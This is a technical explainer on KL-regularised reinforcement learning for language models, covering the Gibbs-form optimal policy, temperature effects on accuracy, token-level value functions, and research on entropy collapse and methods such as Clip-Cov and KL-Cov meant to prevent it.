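Developers who fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning usually penalise its KL divergence from a reference model, typically the model before this training. The reward comes from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer. The best policy gives a response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

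π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ),

as for any choice with a reference policy. Papers on language models write β for the weight on the penalty, which makes β the temperature here and not its inverse. It is also different from the sampling temperature, which rescales a finished model's token scores when it generates text.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/τ). The temperature therefore determines how rare correct answers can be in the reference model and still become common after training.

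| τ | Reference accuracy 20% | Reference accuracy 0.1% | Reference accuracy 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.73% | 0.0007% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 95.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

These are the accuracies of the optimal policy, but a training run may never find an answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts.

Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, study how training approaches the optimum. They show that natural gradient ascent, run in continuous time from the reference model, passes through policies proportional to π_ref exp(λr), where

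λ = (1 − exp(−τt))/τ.

At first, λ is close to t at any temperature. The penalty has a noticeable effect only once t is comparable to 1/τ, and λ then levels off at 1/τ.

With a reward of 0 or 1, every policy on this path keeps the reference proportions among the correct responses and among the incorrect ones, so only the accuracy changes. The KL divergence between the current policy and the optimum therefore equals the divergence between two Bernoulli distributions whose means are the two accuracies. With a reference accuracy of 20 per cent and τ = 0.5, the reference model scores 0.212 below the best score.

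Tan and Hong also analyse a model that repeatedly revises its own answer. They assume that the reward for a revision is the gain in a quality score h, and that the untrained model's moves between answers are reversible with respect to the answers' frequencies in its training data. Repeated revision then converges to a fixed distribution over answers. The printed formula for this distribution lacks a factor of 2 in front of h/τ. If revisions ignore the previous answer, the correct result is the training distribution weighted by exp(h/τ), but the printed formula gives the training distribution unweighted.

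### One token at a time

As shown earlier, the soft Bellman equation gives the same optimal policy as a single choice among whole responses, because the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next text. Under this policy, each next token's probability is its reference probability times exp((V(s′) − V(s))/τ), where s is the text so far and s′ is the text with that token added.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem half the time when it starts with method A and a tenth of the time when it starts with method B. At τ = 0.5, the optimal model's odds of choosing A over B are 2.56 times the reference model's. As the temperature falls toward zero, this factor approaches 5, the ratio of the two success rates. The optimal model still uses B sometimes in this limit, because it then solves the problem with either method.

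To choose the first token well, the model must account for every possible continuation. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes this as the drawback of generating text in order. Even when the score for a whole response is simple, such as whether the final answer is correct, the corresponding token probabilities can be complicated functions of the text so far, because they depend on sums over all the ways to finish it. The advantage is that the model can sample a response in a single pass, without computing the sum over all possible responses.

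### The collapse of entropy

In practice, training often makes language models far less random. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. Entropy fell towards zero while scores rose. The first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, used up 73 per cent of the entropy and produced 76 per cent of the eventual improvement. They fitted the relation

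score = b − a exp(H),

where H is the entropy and a and b are constants. The fit predicts a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when it has no entropy left.

At low entropy this curve is almost straight. If a model starts with an entropy of 0.3 per token, losing 73 per cent of that entropy gives 76 per cent of the possible improvement under the formula, compared with 73 per cent under a straight line. The measurements are therefore better evidence for the trade-off than for its exponential form. Tan and Hong derive the same form from the Gibbs optimum, but they drop higher-order terms at several steps and assume a target accuracy of exactly 1, which the optimum reaches only as τ tends to zero.

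The Gibbs formula does not imply that entropy must vanish. Along the ideal path described above, the entropy of the response to one prompt is

H = h(R) + R H_c + (1 − R) H_i,

where R is the accuracy, h the binary entropy, and H_c and H_i the reference model's entropies among correct and incorrect responses. As R approaches 1, H approaches H_c, which is zero only if there is a single correct response. Müller and Cayci's result on natural policy gradient without a penalty leads to the same limit. A model that always gives one of many correct responses has lost more entropy than the reward requires, so the cause must lie in the training algorithm.

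*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains the entropy collapse as a feedback loop. Training raises the probability of successful responses, which makes the model less random, so it finds fewer new successes and training reinforces an even narrower set. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes most of the collapse to tokens with a positive advantage. It also finds that a model's confidence in its answers tends to be less reliable when its entropy collapses further. *UloRL* (2025) narrows the cause to tokens in correct responses that the model already predicts with high probability. Leaving these tokens out of training made entropy rise in all three models tested.

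PPO and related algorithms limit, or clip, how far one update can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the lower limit tends to raise entropy and the upper limit tends to reduce it. Two experiments with the same entropy bonus can therefore have different entropy if they use different clipping limits.

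### Attempts to prevent it

An ordinary entropy bonus is difficult to use here. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the entropy at each token can be as high as 11.5. A 1,000-token response could therefore receive a bonus of up to 11,500τ if every token counted in full, while a correct answer receives a reward of 1. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also attributes the difficulty to the large vocabulary and long responses, and limits the bonus to selected tokens. A KL penalty avoids the problem because it doesn't reward the policy for choosing tokens that the reference model gives very low probability.

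Raising the sampling temperature during training only delays entropy collapse, according to work reviewed in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). Cui and colleagues instead target the tokens that reduce entropy most, which have both a high probability and a high advantage. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and their KL-Cov method applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe*, the documentation for their code, reports average improvements over GRPO, a standard algorithm for training reasoning models, of 2.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model.

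Later results cast doubt on entropy as a guide to performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that ranking the methods by performance did not give the same order as ranking them by entropy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model solved 71.0 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics test. DAPO scored highest, at 77.2 per cent, but with 64 attempts per problem it solved 92.6 per cent, fewer than the 94.0 per cent solved by another method, KL-Cov.

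This shows that the constants in the fitted relation depend on the method, so a designer cannot use entropy alone to predict which method will score higher. The relation can still hold, because it describes how score and entropy change together within a training run. The number of attempts also matters, since variety helps a model more when it can try again.

Protecting entropy did not guarantee stable training either. In the same study, the accuracy of the larger Clip-Cov model fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer in the required format. When all the responses to a prompt fail, they receive the same reward, and the algorithm has no successful one to reinforce.
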